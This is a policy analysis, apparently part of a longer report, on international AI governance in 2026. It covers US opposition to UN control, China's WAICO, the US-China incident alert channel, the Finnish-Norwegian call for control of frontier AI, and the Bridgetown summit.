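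The argument for including every country from the start is partly about fairness. Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The argument is also practical, because an attacker can work from any country, and a government that helped write a rule cannot easily dismiss it as imposed from abroad.

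Supporters of a small group still have to decide which states should belong. Ho and colleagues suggest either frontier AI states or aligned states with relevant expertise could deal with urgent risks first. Aligned states trust one another and could start soon, but their rules would not bind China. A group of frontier states would have to include both the United States and China, whose rivalry is a large part of the problem.

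### What a regime would cover without them

The table shows the most that each group of countries could cover if every country in it joined, based on the UN Scientific Panel's figures on the world's top 500 AI supercomputers.

| Members | Share of computing power |
|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% |
| Every country except China | 85% |
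| Only the United States and China | 90% |

Two countries could therefore cover nine times as much of this computing power as all the others together.

The members of a regime without China might not keep to its rules for long, even if its 85% coverage looks respectable. The best Chinese models are about three months behind the best publicly available American ones. If safety tests delayed every American release by six months, Chinese models would be about three months ahead, and American companies would have a strong argument for dropping the tests.

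Other countries have some influence. They can keep untested models out of their markets, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But market rules apply to products, and some of the danger arises before there is a product to ban. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during training and tests.

### The United States

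In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the UN Scientific Panel.

Trump repeated the position himself on 22 September 2026, telling the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). He promised not to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the Department of Justice would watch it closely. He also compared people who fear AI with people who had warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

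Trump accepts some kinds of control, and his main objection seems to be to control by foreigners. Earlier that month he had called the threat to human existence a "hoax", but also wrote that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. According to Roytburg, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

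Trump's speech seems to rule out joining even the proposed International AI Organization, whose checks in the United States would cover only the work of regulators. A future president might find such checks easier to accept than foreign inspectors in American data centres.

For now, the administration prefers voluntary measures. In September, Trump brought together several company heads, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). If the companies keep to it, they may become safer, which would also benefit other countries. But self-regulation leaves each company to judge its own conduct, and it gives China no new reason to believe American promises.

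American policy could also change with the next election, in either direction. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. Other governments will want a regime that can survive an American withdrawal, but that is difficult to achieve when the United States has three-quarters of the computing power.

### China

China, by contrast, proposed a new organisation in July 2025, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Brazil was also a founder, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

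By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A country shows interest in a treaty by signing it, but usually takes on its obligations only by ratifying it.

WAICO's stated aims include making AI beneficial, safe and fair. China says it will focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in the global South. WAICO therefore resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative more than the Advanced AI Governance Organization, and its creation gives little indication of whether China would let anyone inspect its data centres. Hosting WAICO gives China influence without requiring it to give up much. China would show much more commitment if it let experts from other member countries test a Chinese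 model before the developer published the weights.

WAICO might become the centre of a rival system, as Roberts and colleagues feared in 2024. But the camps still overlap. Guterres attended the signing, and President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who praised WAICO in July, signed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for international oversight two months later.

China's leaders also speak about the risks differently from Trump. During a visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). This is encouraging, but a leader can easily endorse human control in general, and each government has yet to show what it would give up to secure it.

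### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Two days before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan. He proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That same week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel.

They also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). It therefore covers AI in general, not only the superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders wrote about in 2023.

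US and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new dialogue could be more practical. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. Such an exchange would cover some of the Governance Organization's work on standards, but between only two countries.

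A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on the sender's honesty, since it does not let either government inspect the other's laboratories.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had the same limit. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set it up, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they had been negotiating over a test ban for years, and each could detect most forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory. Neither condition holds for AI, so the new channel may not lead to a treaty nearly as quickly.

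Chips are the main obstacle, because the United States cannot easily use them both to stay ahead of China and to reward it for cooperating. Ho and colleagues suggested offering computing power to states that join a regime, and China badly wants advanced American chips. But Bessent kept export controls out of his September proposal. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they were friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

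American interest in the talks may not last either. Analysts thought Trump had gained little from three meetings with Xi in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Still, Trump agreed to the alert channel the same week he rejected control through the UN. This suggests that the United States would be far more willing to join an arrangement with China alone than one with all 193 UN members.

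### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led a more ambitious appeal, published on 21 September. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Some reports counted more countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

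The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

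Two of those tasks closely match the Advanced AI Governance Organization.

| | Body in the September call | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Yes | Yes |
| Helping states apply them | A task for governments and regional organisations | Yes |
| Checking compliance | It would "enable verification" | Possibly |
| Controlling chips and other inputs | No mention | Possibly |
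| Calling states together at a threshold | Yes | No mention |
| Reasons to join | None given | Access to AI or computing power; import bans |

The signatories are firmer about verification than Ho and colleagues in 2023, when the idea had much less support from governments. But their word "enable" could mean anything from publishing a method to sending inspectors. They also ask UN members only to explore the idea, so a government could satisfy the request by holding a few meetings.

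Convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold would help with a problem that the paper's eight functions cover poorly. If a new model could break into most power grids, governments would need to meet within days, and a body with agreed procedures could arrange that. But the developer would probably know the threshold had been crossed months before anyone else, so the body could do this only if companies or their governments had to report test results to it.

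According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign. Their absence is the larger weakness. But Britain, France and Japan are clearly interested in the subject, since seven weeks later they signed the Paris declaration, which leaves supervision to national authorities. They may be comfortable with common tests and more cautious about a new institution.

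The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. At the UN General Assembly, President Macron of France proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build a leading open-source model, so that nobody would have to be a vassal of the great powers (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). This is close to a Frontier AI Collaborative that develops its own models. Macron also wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves and not depend on a few private companies (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

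The signatories and the rest of the EU produce roughly a quarter of the world's output, which may be too little to attract others through trade. In the earlier trade example, founders with 25% of the market attracted nobody, while founders with 35% doubled the size of their group. Adding Britain, India and Japan would bring the share of output to about 35%. This match is weak evidence, because the example's numbers were invented and output is only a rough guide to the market for AI. But the three countries would make a trade penalty more costly for outsiders. France's participation would matter too, because the Commission president's signature does not commit France.

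### What company heads told the Security Council

France arranged a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the meeting. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. France had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

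In an essay on 12 September, Amodei had gone further, asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and calling for independent evaluators to have full access to the leading laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk supported him publicly, but Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the fears were overblown (Roytburg). Meta's head also wanted to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times.

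Companies rarely ask for limits on their own products. The executives may be sincerely worried and still want rules that bind competitors, and such rules could also protect the companies that already lead. The requests to the Security Council, as Aguirre summarises them, are milder than OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which included an international authority with the power to inspect.

The companies could do a good deal without their government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not, and companies can let foreign evaluators test their models if American law allows it. But they cannot give another country the right to inspect a data centre in Texas if the US government objects. Executives also have reason to be careful, because after Amodei's essay, Trump singled him out while describing his own power over AI companies.

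Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against dangerous AI. He wants every country to act without waiting for a global agreement, by licensing AI companies, holding them liable for serious harm and keeping those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. A few large economies could start this without American or Chinese consent. But, as described earlier, a market ban affects a model only when someone tries to sell it.

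### The Global Dialogue and the Bridgetown summit

When the UN General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel, it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the Panel's preliminary report. It gives countries without AI companies a regular chance to question those that have them, but it cannot make binding rules.

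In September 2026, 135 leaders, representing about 70% of the UN's members, raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week of speeches, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This count doesn't measure how many of them would accept the same rule.

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown co-hosted by Barbados and the UN, Guterres tried to set a deadline for addressing this concern. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible, independent oversight. He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's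 *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

The summit gave the Finnish and Norwegian appeal some momentum. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Lulu Ranne, the minister representing Finland, thought the September call had been heeded at the summit, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

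A year is very short, however, given that UN members took almost that long to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel, and independent oversight would be much more controversial. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the deadline. If the framework has to satisfy every member, the easiest way to finish on time will be to leave the oversight vague.

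### Signs that participation is becoming more likely

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Another friendly meeting would add little to what is already known. The two leaders would reveal more by naming the officials who run the alert channel and defining the incidents they have to report.

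The next serious incident will be a better test of whether the United States and China are ready for inspections. If the American government warned China about a failure at an American company before the press found out, and China later did the same, each would have accepted some embarrassment to make the other safer. If an incident like the Hugging Face breach became public and neither government had used the channel, it would be hard to believe that they were ready.

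American and Chinese officials could go further by testing models together. They could begin with an open-weight model, which exposes no secrets, and see whether they get the same results. It would be a much stronger sign if each country let the other's experts help test one of its closed models, because that would show that the two governments had found a way to protect commercial and military secrets, as any serious verification scheme must.

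The United States might also follow international rules without joining anything. It has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it treats most of the convention's rules as binding. If American law required the same tests before release as European or Japanese law, other countries would get much of the benefit of American membership, but they would still lack an independent way to check that American regulators enforced the law. National laws therefore deserve at least as much attention as lists of signatories.

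The useful evidence on WAICO will be which countries ratify after China and whether it adopts standards that Chinese developers have to meet. Fears of two rival systems would fade if WAICO and the Paris signatories accepted each other's test results. If neither did, companies would have to choose one system or pay for testing under both.

Support for the September call would become more serious if Britain, France and Japan endorsed it, or if the General Assembly appointed and funded a group to draft an agreement. In an Assembly vote, the positions of the two leading AI states would matter more than the size of the majority. The large majority for the UN Scientific Panel, for instance, did not include the United States.

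It would be a bad sign if the United States penalized countries that join an AI institution, or if China suspended its AI dialogue with the United States because of a dispute over chips. China similarly suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. If the two governments kept talking about AI safety through such a dispute, that would show they value the talks for their own sake.
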